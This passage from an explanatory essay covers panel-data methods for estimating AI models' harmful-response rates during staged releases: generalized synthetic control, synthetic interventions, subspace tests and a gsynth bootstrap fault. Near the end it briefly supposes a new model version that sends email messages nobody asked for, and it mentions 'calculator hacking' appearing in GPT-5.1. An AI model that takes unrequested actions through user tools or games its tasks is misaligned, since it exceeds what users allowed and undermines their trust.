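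In the three-group example, the replayed rates stay at 20, 40 and 30 every week, so the developer would learn that the factor does not affect the new version and could forecast week 5 without knowing the size of the shock. If the new version had instead kept the old intercepts and half of the old sensitivity, the replayed rates in weeks 1 to 4 would be 10, 11, 12 and 11 in group A, and 20, 25, 30 and 25 in group B. The developer could then work out the new loadings, 1 for A and 5 for B, but would still need to forecast the factor. The new version's week 5 rates in A and B would be 13 and 35 if the factor reached 3, or 11 and 25 if it stayed at 1.

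A labelled replay would thus let the developer estimate how a new version responds to shocks, rather than guess that it responds as the old one did. The developer would still have to forecast the factors and the mix of users, but that is a smaller problem than forecasting the new version's behaviour from nothing. The replay would also show whether a rise in the pooled forecast comes from one group or all of them, and the developer could reweight the groups if it expected the mix to change.

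OpenAI removed account-linked identifiers from the conversations before using them, so a developer working the same way would first have to attach a coarse group label, such as country or main use. Dividing the sample into groups and weeks also leaves few harmful responses in each cell. Replay partly helps with this because the new version can answer each prefix several times, which ordinary logs don't allow. Repeated answers reduce the error from randomness in the responses, but not the error from sampling only some of the conversations.

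Once the new version is live, the developer can also run the replay in reverse, having the old version answer prefixes from the new version's conversations. This estimates Y_it(old) for weeks when nobody was using the old version, including the effects of any shocks in those weeks. The estimate includes the environment error, and it applies to conversations that the new version has already influenced. The developer must also still be able to run the old version with its original tools and system prompt. Otherwise, the developer has to infer the old version's rate from groups that stayed on it.

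## Election-day registration and voter turnout: imputing the old version's outcome

The *generalized synthetic control* method uses units that never changed to estimate what would have happened to other units without a change. Xu (2017), who developed it in *Generalized Synthetic Control Method*, applied it to American states that began to let people register to vote on election day. A developer partway through a staged release has a similar gap in its data, because it doesn't know what harm rate the groups on the new version would have had on the old one.

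Most US states require citizens to register before they vote, often on a separate trip. By 2012, nine states let them register at the polling station on election day. Maine, Minnesota and Wisconsin adopted this reform in the mid-1970s; Idaho, New Hampshire and Wyoming in the 1990s; and Montana, Iowa and Connecticut later. Xu's panel covers these nine states and 38 donor states that kept the old rule, over the 24 presidential elections from 1920 to 2012. The outcome is turnout as a percentage of the voting-age population. In the AI usage logs, the states correspond to user groups, the elections to weeks, and the old registration rule to the old version of the model.

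Earlier studies, most of them based on surveys of individuals, estimated the reform's effect at 5 to 14 percentage points. But states choose their own registration laws, and turnout is generally higher in the states that chose this one. The usual remedy is *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in turnout in the other states from the change in the adopting states over the same period. It relies on the additive model and estimates the effect at 0.87 points, with a standard error of 3.01. This estimate is right only if turnout in both sets of states would have moved in parallel without the reform. That seems unlikely, because the additive model's predictions for the adopting states differ from their actual turnout even in the elections before the reform.

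### Bai's least-squares estimator

Xu's method builds on the estimator that Bai proposed for the full interactive model,

Y_it = x_it′β + λ_i′f_t + e_it,

where x_it lists the measured characteristics of unit i in period t and β contains their coefficients. Bai chooses the coefficients, factors and loadings that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. An analyst who knew the factors and loadings could get β from an ordinary regression. An analyst who knew β could get the factors from a principal component analysis of whatever x_it′β left unexplained. Since the analyst knows neither, the algorithm alternates between them:

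1. Start from a guess at β, such as the estimate from the additive model.
2. Subtract x_it′β from every outcome and compute the first r principal components of the remainder. These are the r time series that together account for as much of the remaining variation as possible. They become the estimated factors.
3. Subtract the estimated λ_i′f_t from the original outcomes and regress the result on x_it to get a new β.
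4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Let w_i be the vector of unit i's remainders over all T periods, and let N be the number of units. The columns of the factor matrix F are √T times the eigenvectors of Σ w_i w_i′/(NT) with the r largest eigenvalues. The loadings are λ_i = F′w_i/T.

If the measured characteristics were correlated with the factors and loadings, an ordinary regression would wrongly attribute part of the shocks' effect to the characteristics. Bai allows for this correlation and proves that the estimate of β converges to the true value as the numbers of units and periods both grow.

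The most direct way to estimate a reform's effect is to add an indicator D_it to the characteristics and use its coefficient. D_it equals 1 where unit i has the reform in period t and 0 elsewhere. This method assumes the reform has the same effect in every unit and period.

### A regression that controls for too much

If the effect varies, the direct regression can give the wrong average, however much data is used. Cardoso, Ferman and Fernandes (2026), in *Treatment-effect heterogeneity and interactive fixed effects*, consider an effect of the form γ + μ_i′g_t. The first part, γ, is the same for all treated units and periods. The second part varies because conditions g_t, which all units share, change the effect by a different amount in each unit. For example, the effect of a job-search programme may depend on national unemployment, and more so for some people than for others.

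The varying part of the effect is a product of loadings and factors. Its loadings are zero for units without the reform, and its factors are zero before the reform begins. Least squares cannot distinguish it from an ordinary shock, so the regression includes it in the estimated factors and removes it with them. The coefficient on the indicator then converges to γ instead of the average effect.

Cardoso and colleagues simulated panels in which half the units received a treatment for the second half of the periods. The true average effect was 2, and γ was 1. With 50 units and 50 periods, the direct regression gave 0.99 on average, while Xu's method gave 2.02. With 1,000 units and 1,000 periods, the results were 1.00 and 2.00, so more data narrowed the regression's estimates around the wrong value. When the effect was the same everywhere, both methods recovered it, and the regression was slightly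 more precise because it used more of the data.

The bias disappears if the varying part of the effect averages zero over the treated cells, or if those cells make up a negligible share of a large panel. If the effect varies only over time, giving each period its own coefficient also removes the bias.

Cardoso and colleagues also applied the methods to a French programme of enterprise zones, using 148 areas around Paris. The direct regression showed almost no effect (0.3%) on the rate at which people left unemployment for unrecorded reasons, while four methods that avoid the problem gave increases of about 4% to 5%. For the rate at which people left unemployment for a job, the regression gave an increase of about 4%, Xu's method a fall of about 16%, and the other three methods falls of 3% or less. The first comparison fits the theory well. The second is hard to interpret because the alternatives'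 estimates differ so much, and because the panel has only seven periods before the programme, which is few for Xu's method.

A new model version could easily have an effect of this kind. In the three-group example, the new version doubles each group's intercept and removes the factor's influence, so its effect on group i is a_i − λ_i f_t, which has no common part. The a_i term causes a further problem because it differs between groups but not between weeks. Cardoso and colleagues show that the estimated factors can then duplicate the treatment indicator, and the regression may have no single best answer.

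### Imputation in three steps

Xu avoids this problem by keeping the treated units' outcomes after the reform out of the estimation altogether. The method has three steps:

1. Fit Bai's model to the donors alone, over all periods. This gives β and the value of every factor in every period, including the periods after the reform.
2. For each treated unit, regress its outcomes before the reform, net of x_it′β, on the factors for those periods. The coefficients are the unit's loadings. If the model includes additive effects, the same regression estimates the unit's intercept.
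3. For each period after the reform, combine the unit's loadings with the factors from the donors. The imputed outcome without the reform is x_it′β + λ_i′f_t.

The estimated effect is the observed outcome minus the imputed one. It can differ between units and periods, and the analyst can average it in any way afterwards.

The model supplies only the outcome without the reform, so a developer must still take the new version's own harm rate from the logs.

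The method takes its name from synthetic control, an older technique that imputes a treated unit's outcome as a weighted average of donors. Xu's imputation also amounts to weighting the donors, but some weights can be negative. In the manual for gsynth, Xu's software package for the method, the weights for Wisconsin run from −0.067 for Kentucky to 0.056 for Massachusetts. They apply to turnout after the additive effects and measured characteristics are removed.

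The method relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the same factors affect donors and treated units throughout, with loadings that stay constant. (Loadings that change can show up in the fit as extra factors.) The second is that the decision to adopt the reform is unrelated to the errors e_it, although it may depend on the loadings and factors. Xu's example is a state that passes a law because public opinion there has become more liberal. A factor can capture that change in opinion if it is part of a national shift that affects some states more than others.

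The second assumption would hold in a staged release if the developer started with groups that respond strongly to new jailbreaks, but not if it chose a group because its harm rate jumped last week. Part of such a jump is usually noise that would have faded anyway, and the method would wrongly attribute some of the fall to the new version.

### The three steps on the example panel

In the three-group example, C is the only donor. C averages 21 over weeks 1 to 4, and its readings differ from that average by −6, 0, 6 and 0 in those weeks and by 12 in week 5. With one donor and no noise, these differences equal the factor up to a constant multiple.

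Over the first four weeks, A's readings differ from their average of 12 by −2, 0, 2 and 0, a third as much as C's. B's differ from their average of 30 by −10, 0, 10 and 0, five-thirds as much as C's. In week 5, C is 12 above its average, so the imputed old-version rates are 12 + 12/3 = 16 in A and 30 + 12 × 5/3 = 50 in B. The original table's scale gives the same rates. There, C has an intercept of 15 and a loading of 6, so its week-5 reading of 33 corresponds to a factor of 3.

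| Method | Old-version rate, A | Effect in A | Old-version rate, B | Effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 12 | +8 | 30 | +10 |
| Difference-in-differences against C | 24 | −4 | 42 | −2 |
| Factor model | 16 | +4 | 50 | −10 |

The factor model's answers are the true ones. To get the effects, the developer subtracts 16 and 50 from the new version's observed rates of 20 and 40. (C's rate under the new version, which C has never used, is a separate problem.)

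One donor is far too few when the readings are noisy. Suppose chance raises C's week-5 reading from 33 to 36. The imputed rate then rises by 1 in A and by 5 in B, because the method scales C's error by the same ratios as real changes in C's rate. If C produced 100,000 responses a week, its reading would typically be off by about 6 from counting error alone. That would move B's imputed rate by about 10, as much as the effect the developer wants to measure. With many donors, much of this noise averages out of the estimated factors.

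The example also involves *extrapolation*, since A responds less than any donor and B responds more. The arithmetic is still correct because the model is exactly right, but with real data no donor would show how such a group behaves. *Gsynth Program*, a chapter in the manual for fect, the package that has absorbed gsynth, documents an option that restricts each treated unit's loading to a weighted average of the donors' loadings. This is safer when the model may be wrong, but with C as the only donor, it would give A and B the same loading as C and produce the same answers as difference-in-differences. A developer planning a staged release would do better to keep some strongly and some weakly responding groups on the old version.

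### How many factors

The analyst must choose the number of factors, r. Too few leave some shared shocks in the errors, while too many fit noise. Xu chooses r by *cross-validation*, which tests each candidate value on data left out of the fit. For a given r, the procedure estimates the factors from the donors. It then leaves out one pre-reform election in all the adopting states, estimates those states' loadings from their other pre-reform elections, and predicts turnout in the one left out. It repeats this for every pre-reform election and selects the r with the smallest average squared error.

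For turnout, this rule selects two factors in addition to the additive effects. The choice has a large influence on the result. mlsynth's *Generalized synthetic control*, a replication published with a Python library, reproduces Xu's estimate exactly and also reports what other choices would have given:

| Number of factors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 20.68 | 11.95 | 10.33 | 11.41 | 16.24 | 16.09 |
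| Estimated effect (points) | 1.26 | 3.56 | 5.13 | 2.36 | 3.72 | 4.48 |

Models with one, two and three factors predict almost equally well, but their estimated effects range from 2.4 to 5.1 points. Xu's two-factor estimate is the highest of the six.

The selection rule has also changed since 2017. The current default tests predictions on a random tenth of the donor states at a time, so its result depends on the random seed. In the replication's six runs on the turnout data, the rule selected one factor three times, two factors twice and four factors once. Someone who ran the package now with its default settings could report 3.6, 3.7 or 5.1 points from the same data. A developer would have the same problem with a harm panel and should report the estimate for every plausible number of factors.

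### The turnout result

With two factors, Xu estimates that election-day registration raised turnout by 5.13 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.27. Adjusting for two other registration reforms changes the estimate to 4.90. The corresponding difference-in-differences estimates are 0.87 and 0.78, with larger standard errors, so the estimated effect is statistically significant only when the factors are included.

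The first factor plausibly reflects the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which removed poll taxes, literacy tests and other barriers. It rises sharply when turnout in the South rose after the Act. The 11 states with the largest loadings on it are the 11 states of the former Confederacy, although the algorithm had no information about which states were southern. An additive model treats the rise as partly national, so it predicts too much turnout in adopting states such as Maine and Minnesota and understates the reform's effect. The second factor is harder to interpret, but it includes a decline in turnout in many states in recent decades.

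Xu's predictions match actual turnout in the adopting states closely before the reform and diverge from it afterwards. The earlier match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method fits the loadings to produce it. The loadings of the nine adopting states mostly lie within the range of the donors' loadings, which is more reassuring because it means the method seldom has to extrapolate.

The estimates behind this average differ widely across the three waves of adoption. The estimated effect is 7.27 points in Maine, Minnesota and Wisconsin (standard error 3.33), 2.17 in Idaho, New Hampshire and Wyoming (2.82), and −1.14 in Montana, Iowa and Connecticut (3.00). Xu suggests that later reforms had less room to raise turnout because a 1993 federal law had already made registration easier everywhere. Xu also suggests that the second-wave states adopted the reform largely to avoid that law's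 requirements, and that the early states may have had more citizens who wanted to vote and found registration an obstacle.

These explanations are reasonable, but the data support the pattern only weakly. The first wave's estimate differs from each of the other two by 5 to 8 points, and each difference has a standard error of over 4 points if the estimates are treated as independent. Xu also notes that Keele and Minozzi, who used finer municipal data, found almost no effect in Wisconsin, though their estimate reflects little of what happened in the state's two largest cities.

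If the waves really differ, anyone who applied the effect measured in the first three states to the next six would have badly overestimated it. The same problem could arise in a staged release, because the first groups to receive a new model version may differ from the groups that get it later. A good estimate of the old version's rate in the early groups does not correct for that difference.

### Standard errors and data requirements

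The usual bootstrap draws whole states at random from the panel, but it is unreliable with only nine adopting states. Xu instead builds artificial panels from the fitted model.

The procedure repeatedly picks a donor at random, treats it as if it had adopted the reform, and predicts its turnout from the other donors. The errors from these predictions form a pool of *prediction errors*. The procedure then creates many artificial panels by adding noise to the model's fitted values. The noise comes from the original fit's residuals for the donors and from the pool of prediction errors for the adopting states. The standard error is the spread of the estimated effect across the artificial panels.

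The two kinds of noise have to differ because the model has already fitted some of the donors' noise, so its residuals for the donors are smaller than its errors for a state it did not use to estimate the factors. The procedure draws a state's whole series of errors at once because a state with unexpectedly high turnout in one election often has unexpectedly high turnout in the next.

The bootstrap assumes that prediction errors for the donors are typical of those for the treated units. This would often be false for user groups, because they differ in size. At the same harm rate, a group with 10,000 responses a week has about three times as much counting error as one with 100,000. If the early groups in a release are small and the donors are large, the bootstrap will make the estimate look too precise. The developer would need groups of similar size or a bootstrap that adjusts for group size.

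Xu advises caution with fewer than 10 periods before the change or fewer than 40 donors. The turnout panel has 38 donors. A treated unit's loadings are estimated from its own periods before the change, so with few such periods the loadings are imprecise and the estimated effect can be biased.

Above these minimums, adding early periods and donors reduces the error only modestly. In Xu's simulations with five treated units and a true effect of about 5, the typical error fell from 0.59 with 15 early periods and 40 donors to 0.47 with 50 early periods and 200 donors. Adding treated units helped more. With 15 early periods and 40 donors, the typical error fell from 1.16 with one treated unit to 0.38 with 20. Most of the remaining error is the treated units' own noise, which no choice of donors can remove.

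Even when the factor model is correct, it can still have a larger overall error than difference-in-differences. Xu's *Supplementary Materials for Generalized Synthetic Control Method* compares the two on data simulated with two factors. When the loadings of treated units and donors had the same range, the factor model had the smaller overall error in three of four settings, and its bias was at most 0.023, compared with up to 0.46 for difference-in-differences. When the ranges overlapped much less, the factor model was still nearly unbiased but more variable, and difference-in-differences had the smaller overall error in three of four settings.

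To meet these requirements, a developer would need to keep about 40 user groups on the old version during the release and have at least ten weeks of earlier logs for every group. Ten weeks is close to the whole interval between some of the ChatGPT versions that Williams and colleagues studied. Using days instead of weeks would give more periods, but each cell would contain fewer harmful responses, and weekday patterns would add factors to the model.

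### The fault in gsynth

Many researchers use these methods through the gsynth package, which had over 300 downloads a week in April 2026. For almost nine years, one combination of its settings could produce standard errors that were far too small. Green and Aronow (2026) identified the fault in *Undocumented Behavior in the gsynth R package and its Consequences* and traced it to published work.

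The fault affected IFE-EM, a second estimator in the package, which economists Laurent Gobillon and Thierry Magnac proposed. Xu's method estimates the factors from donors only, while IFE-EM also uses the treated units' outcomes from before the reform. When a user combined IFE-EM with the bootstrap described above, the package skipped the stage that collects prediction errors and used the smaller residuals from the original fit for every unit.

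A model with too many factors makes those residuals tiny. Green and Aronow show this with simulated data that contain no factors and no effect, only noise that changes slowly over time. Cross-validation selected seven factors, which explained 99.7% of the variation among the donors. The package then reported an effect of 0.09 with a standard error of 0.006. Cross-validation failed because each left-out period closely resembled the periods next to it, so a model that had fitted the noise in those neighboring periods could also predict the left-out one well.

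The fault was also serious with real data. Green and Aronow took 16 economic, political and demographic measures for American states, repeatedly picked five states at random, and pretended that a policy had begun there. There was no policy, so a 95% confidence interval should have included zero about 95% of the time. With the faulty combination, it did so only 49.1% of the time. With Xu's own method, which estimates the factors from donors only, the interval included zero more than 90% of the time for 15 of the 16 measures. With difference-in-differences, it did so for all 16.

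Green and Aronow then searched the replication files of the *American Political Science Review* and found three studies whose results the fault had affected:

- Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) had found that *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that ended bans on corporate campaign spending, led affected states to lower corporate taxes and adopt tort laws that favoured business. Restoring the missing stage raised the standard error for the top corporate tax rate by 67%, and none of the findings remained significant.
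- Alsaadi (2025) had found that more people mobilised in support of autocracies in which an ethnic minority excludes a single majority group. The finding survived the correction, but not the switch to Xu's original method, which made the standard error almost five times as large.
- Eibl and Hertog (2023) had found that movements seeking to overthrow the government led oil-rich states to provide more public services. The correction made the standard errors 3.5 to 5 times as large and left one of four results significant. With Xu's original method, none was.

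Many of the new intervals are wide enough to include both zero and large effects, so the loss of significance does not show that the effects are absent.

In *A Response to Green and Aronow (2026)*, Xu (2026) accepted the finding and expressed regret for the error. Xu also argued that restoring the missing stage is not enough for IFE-EM. Even with a donor left out, IFE-EM still uses the treated units' early outcomes to estimate the factors, so the prediction errors are not truly out of sample. In simulations with slowly changing noise, IFE-EM's nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 35.5% of the time with the fault and 36.5% after the correction, compared with 96% for Xu's original method.

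The fault went unnoticed for so long partly because Xu had tested the routine only on data whose errors were independent across periods. On such data, the intervals were too wide, so they passed the test.

Xu reanalysed the three studies and broadly agreed with Green and Aronow, with partial exceptions for health equity in the study of oil-rich states and tort law after *Citizens United*. Xu still finds a significant effect for tort law (p = 0.003), but adds that the standard error may be too small because most states changed these laws within a few years and then left them alone, leaving very little variation. The tort law exception therefore doesn't deserve much weight.

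The turnout estimate does not depend on the faulty routine, because it uses factors from the donors only. Independent code in mlsynth gives a standard error of 2.18, close to the published 2.27. Selecting too many factors is a more relevant worry, since it affects both estimators. In Xu's simulations with two true factors and strongly persistent errors, the package's old cross-validation rule selected three or more factors in 76% of cases, compared with 3% for the new default. In September 2026, Green and Aronow reported two further differences between the published bootstrap and the code for Xu's original method in an older version of gsynth. They did not investigate whether these differences affect results.

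According to the *IFE-EM & MC* chapter of the current gsynth manual, the package now stops with an error if a user requests the faulty combination. The manual also recommends two checks with every analysis. The first is a plot of the loadings, which shows whether the treated units lie within the range of the donors. The second is a *placebo test*, which treats the last few periods before the reform as though the reform had already begun and checks that the estimated effect is close to zero.

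Weekly harm rates probably have persistent errors too, since a jailbreak may circulate within one user group for weeks. A developer could test for the resulting problems before the new version exists by repeating Green and Aronow's experiment on old logs. It would repeatedly pick a few user groups at random, pretend they switched versions in some past week, and count how often the 95% interval excludes zero. If that happens much more than one time in 20, the method's intervals are too narrow for that panel.

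## Discounts tested on 25 customer groups: predicting a version a group has not used

During a staged release, a developer wants to know how the new version will behave in groups that don't have it yet. Imputing the old version's outcome, as in the turnout study, doesn't answer this question. *Synthetic Interventions* (Agarwal, Shah and Shen, 2020) introduced a method that predicts a unit's outcome under a treatment the unit has never had, using data from other units that have had it.

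The cleanest test of the method uses data from a large e-commerce company that tried four price levels on each of its customer groups. The company had measured every outcome, so the researchers could hide half of them and compare their predictions with the hidden values. The price levels correspond to AI model versions, and the customer groups to user groups. The claims about harm rates below are inferred from the panel model.

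### A table with three dimensions

The factor model used so far describes a table of groups by weeks. Agarwal and colleagues add a third dimension for the treatment. The larger table has a cell for every combination of group, week and version, and the logs fill in only some of the cells. Their model for a cell is

Y_it(d) = Σ_ℓ λ_iℓ f_tℓ g_dℓ + e_it(d),

where d is the version and the sum runs over r factors. The loadings λ_iℓ and factors f_tℓ have the same meaning as before. The new term g_dℓ is the strength with which factor ℓ acts under version d.

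The three-group example fits this form if the intercept counts as a loading on a factor that always equals 1. The loadings are then (10, 2) for A, (20, 10) for B and (15, 6) for C, and the factors in week t are (1, f_t). The old version has g = (1, 1), which reproduces the original model. The new version has g = (2, 0), because it doubles the intercepts and removes the effect of the shock.

The method can work with a weaker assumption,

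Y_it(d) = λ_i′f_t(d) + e_it(d),

which lets the factors take any values at all under the new version. Only the loadings have to stay the same, and they have to do so across versions as well as over time. In other words, the loadings describe lasting traits of the users, and a new version can change what those traits lead to but not the traits themselves.

Suppose C's loadings are a weighted sum of the loadings of groups that already have the new version, λ_C = Σ_j w_j λ_j. Multiplying both sides by f_t(d) shows that C's harm rate, apart from noise, is the same weighted sum of those groups' harm rates in every week and under every version. The developer can estimate the weights while everyone is on the old version, then apply them to those groups' harm rates after the release to predict C's.

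### Learning the weights and moving them

The donor groups here are the ones that have switched, whereas in the turnout study they were the states that had not. The estimator has three steps:

1. Arrange the donors' old-version harm rates in a matrix with one row for each of the T₀ weeks before the release and one column per donor. Decompose it into a sum of terms s_ℓ u_ℓ v_ℓ′, where u_ℓ is a pattern over weeks, v_ℓ is a pattern over groups, and s_ℓ measures the size of the term. Keep the k largest terms and discard the rest as noise.
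2. Regress the target group's old-version rates, y, on the reduced matrix. The weights are ŵ = Σ_ℓ (1/s_ℓ) v_ℓ u_ℓ′y, summed over the k terms.
3. In each week after the release, predict the target's new-version rate as Σ_j ŵ_j Y_jt(new), and average the predictions over the T₁ weeks of interest.

Statisticians call the first two steps *principal component regression*. Without the reduction to k terms, a regression with as many donors as weeks could reproduce the target's past perfectly by fitting noise, and its weights would predict poorly after the release.

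In the example, A and B are the donors and C is the target. Each of C's readings in weeks 1 to 4 (15, 21, 27 and 21) is half of A's reading plus half of B's for that week. No other pair of weights fits. In week 5, A and B have rates of 20 and 40 under the new version, so the method correctly predicts 30 for C. Making this prediction does not require knowing that the new version doubles intercepts or ignores the shock.

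A plain average of A and B would also have given 30, but only because C lies midway between them. A group with an intercept of 12.5 and a loading of 4 has early readings of 12.5, 16.5, 20.5 and 16.5, which are three-quarters of A's plus a quarter of B's. The method again correctly predicts this group's new-version rate, 25, while the plain average is still 30.

### The discount experiment

The company sorted its users into 25 groups of about 10,000 by how much time and money they had spent on the platform. It then randomly divided each group into four parts. One part paid the full subscription price, and the others got discounts of 10%, 30% and 50%. This made 100 small experiments, and the company recorded the average engagement in each one every day for eight days.

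The researchers gave the estimator every group's results at full price, but at only one discount per group: 10% for groups 1 to 8, 30% for groups 9 to 16, and 50% for groups 17 to 25. They then used it to predict the results of the other 50 experiments. To predict group 20's engagement at the 10% discount, for example, the estimator used full-price data to calculate weights relating group 20 to groups 1 to 8, then applied those weights to the engagement of groups 1 to 8 at the 10% discount.

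The score for each prediction was

1 − (error of the method)² / (error of the baseline)²,

where the baseline is the average engagement of all the donor groups at that discount. A score of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the baseline. The median scores were 0.98 for the 10% discount and 0.99 for the other two. A score of 0.98 means that the method's error was about 14% as large as the baseline's.

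These results are excellent, but the baseline was easy to beat because it gives every group the same forecast, and the company had formed the groups to differ in engagement. A more natural baseline would take the group's own engagement at full price and add the average change that the discount produced in the donor groups. This is the additive model, and the published scores don't show whether synthetic interventions would beat it. Medians also don't show the worst predictions, which would matter most to a developer assessing harm.

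The researchers also found that two factors captured over 99% of the variation in the full table. They computed this on engagement levels, so the 99% includes fixed differences between heavy and light users. It is therefore weak evidence that two factors also describe how responses to discounts differ between groups.

The test was also easier than any staged release in one respect, because the estimator learned its weights from full-price results collected over the same eight days as the discount results. The weights had to remain valid across prices but not over time. In a staged release, a developer has to learn weights in the weeks before the release and use them in the weeks after it, when loading drift may have made them out of date.

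Engagement is also much easier to measure than harm, because every user contributes to the average every day. One of the experiment's cells had about 2,500 users. If each received 50 responses a week from a model with a harm rate of 10 per 100,000, the cell would produce about 14 harmful responses in eight days, or fewer than two a day. Counting error alone would make the eight-day total uncertain by about a quarter, and the daily counts would be almost useless for learning weights.

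The same team's second test was harder and gave much weaker results. It covered 27 countries at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, with daily deaths as the outcome and low, moderate or severe reductions in people's movement as the treatments. The researchers learned weights from the 20 days before each country reached 80 deaths and predicted the next 15 days, leaving out one country at a time. The median scores were 0.46 for low, 0.80 for moderate and 0.08 for severe reductions. They attribute the lowest score to the small differences between countries with severe reductions, nearly all of which had few deaths. This explanation is plausible, because the score measures only how well the method predicts differences between units. But this test resembles a staged release more closely than the discount experiment does, since the countries were not assigned at random and the weights had to carry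 over to a later period.

### The confidence interval

The 2025 journal version of *Synthetic Interventions* proves that the basic estimator converges to the right answer but provides a confidence interval only for a modified one. As mlsynth's *Synthetic Interventions (SI)* explains, the modified estimator makes its prediction from just k donors, chosen so that their early outcomes are as independent of each other as possible. The 95% interval is

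θ̂ ± 1.96 σ̂ ‖ŵ‖ / √T₁,

where θ̂ is the predicted average over the T₁ weeks, σ̂ is the estimated noise in one group's weekly reading, and ‖ŵ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With weights of one half on A and B, ‖ŵ‖ is 0.71. If the noise were 5 per 100,000 and the developer averaged four weeks, the interval for C would be about 30 ± 3.5.

Using only k donors makes the prediction much less precise when harm is rare. A developer with 50 groups on the new version and a panel with two factors would base the prediction on only two of those groups, although averaging over all 50 could remove much of the counting error. The basic estimator uses all 50 but does not give a valid interval.

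The interval also needs a long history and a short forecast to be reliable. In mlsynth's simulations with 80 early periods, four later ones and stable factors, 95% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. With 30 early periods, ten later ones and factors that drifted without returning to a fixed level, they contained it only 52% of the time. A developer with three months of weekly logs has 13 early periods. If harm rates follow trends such as the gradual spread of jailbreaks, that developer's situation is closer to the second simulation.

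The proof also assumes that every reading has the same amount of noise, but for rare events, counting error grows with the square root of the rate. If a new version quadrupled harm in the donor groups, the noise in their readings would double, and an interval based only on old-version noise would be half as wide as it should be. By default, mlsynth also estimates the noise from the donors' readings after the release, which should bring the interval closer to the correct width.

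The method predicts a group's mean rate, which can hide a few users who account for most of the harm. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) discusses newer models of the whole distribution of outcomes under a treatment, rather than only the mean.

### The subspace test

The weights carry over only if the new version affects groups through differences that already showed in the early weeks. An early draft of the paper includes a check for this, the *subspace test*. Let the columns of V_pre be the main patterns across donor groups before the release, and let the columns of V_post be the patterns afterwards, all with length 1. The test statistic is

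τ = ‖(I − V_pre V_pre′) V_post‖²,

which measures how much of the later patterns cannot be built from the early ones. It is zero if the early patterns account for everything, and it cannot exceed the number of later patterns. In their applications, the researchers rejected the transfer if τ was more than 5% of that maximum.

Suppose three donor groups have equal harm rates in every early week, so the only early pattern is (1, 1, 1). After the release, the third group's rate is twice that of the other two, and the pattern becomes (1, 1, 2). Scaling both patterns to length 1 gives τ = 1/9, or about 0.11. This exceeds the limit of 0.05, so the test correctly flags a difference between the third group and the others that was absent from the old logs.

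The test needs more donors than early patterns. If A and B are the only donors and there are two patterns before the release, any later pair of rates is a combination of those patterns, so τ is always zero.

The data passed the subspace test for all three discounts and all three levels of COVID restrictions. One restriction level had a median score of 0.08, so passing does not guarantee a good prediction. The test did reject a well-known dataset on cigarette sales in California and 38 other states, with τ = 1.64 against a limit of 0.15. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt earlier estimates of the effect of California's anti-tobacco programme. When Agarwal and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2024, they left out the subspace test and the discount experiment and made tobacco policy their main application.

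A more direct check is to hide one donor at a time and predict its outcome from the other donors. In mlsynth's reproduction of the tobacco study, 95% prediction intervals contained the true sales in 26 of 38 states that had kept their policies, 6 of 7 that had raised taxes and 3 of 5 with anti-tobacco programmes. The total was 35 of 50, whereas accurate intervals would contain 47 or 48. A developer could run this check during a staged release once enough groups had the new version.

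### A trait that only the waiting group has

Now suppose that many of C's users, unlike those in A and B, have connected the model to their email. The old version rarely used the connection, so it had no visible effect on C's harm rate. The new version uses it often and sometimes sends messages that nobody asked for, which adds 25 harmful responses per 100,000.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
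| Intercept | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Loading on the shock | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Hidden trait | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New version, predicted | | | 30 |
| New version, true | 20 | 40 | 55 |

The readings for weeks 1 to 4 are the same as before, so the weights are still one half each and the prediction is still 30. C's true rate is 55. If C accounts for half of all responses and A and B for a quarter each, the developer would forecast an overall rate of 30 when the true rate is 42.5. The confidence interval would not reflect this error, because it measures noise around the prediction and assumes that C's loadings are a combination of A's and B's.

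Adding donors would solve the problem only if some of them had the trait. With a hundred donors that lack it, the patterns across donors would look the same before and after the release, and the subspace test would pass. Hiding one donor at a time and predicting it from the others would also give good results, because the donors resemble each other. Neither check uses data on how C behaves under the new version.

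mlsynth illustrates a similar failure with simulated data. When the assumptions held, the typical error was 0.53 in the early periods and 0.24 in the later prediction. When the target's loadings changed under the new treatment, the early error was almost the same, at 0.55, but the prediction was off by 7.46. The documentation recommends checking the predictions for held-out donors, but in this simulation only the target's loadings change, so that check would pass too.

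According to the same documentation, a target that no combination of donors can match will have a poor early fit. This is true only if the missing trait already affects outcomes. No combination of donors can match C, yet its early fit is perfect. The documentation's own simulation of a poor fit has two factors and eleven donors with random loadings, so some combination of donors can match any target, and no trait is really missing. The fit is poor because the target needs large weights, which magnify the donors' noise.

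Traits of this kind are a realistic concern for AI models because new versions bring new tools and behaviors. For example, calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so logs from GPT-5 could not have shown which users would be exposed to it. The risk is greatest when a developer chooses the early groups for convenience, because employees and paying volunteers may include few teenagers, people in crisis or speakers of less common languages.

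Allowing loadings to change does not help before C has the new version. Bai and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference Using Factor Models*, let a unit's loadings change with treatment, but they estimate the new loadings from that unit's own outcomes after the change. Replay might reveal the extra harm before release if the developer gave the new version a working copy of the email connection and had it answer prefixes from C's own conversations.

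### When the developer can randomise

The surest way to find the hidden trait is to give the new version to some randomly chosen users in every group. The developer can then measure each group's new-version rate directly and compare it with the rate among the group's other users in the same week. This comparison doesn't require factors, fixed loadings or early weeks, and in C it would give 55 on average. Choosing whole groups at random is less reliable, because if C is the only group with the trait and half of the groups switch, the donors have a 50% chance of lacking the trait.

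With random assignment inside every group, the factor model is mainly useful for reducing noise. Suppose C produces 100,000 responses a week and 5% come from the new version. If the true rate is 55 per 100,000, those 5,000 responses would include 2.75 harmful ones on average, and the measured rate would typically be off by about 33 per 100,000. One week of data could not distinguish 55 from 30. Ten weeks at 5%, or one week at 50%, would reduce the typical error to about 10. A prediction from larger groups could be much more precise, but it might be biased.

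A developer could use the prediction from other groups as a provisional figure while a group has little data of its own, then rely more on the direct readings as they accumulate. A persistent gap between the two estimates would suggest that the group has a trait the others lack, which checks on donors alone cannot detect.

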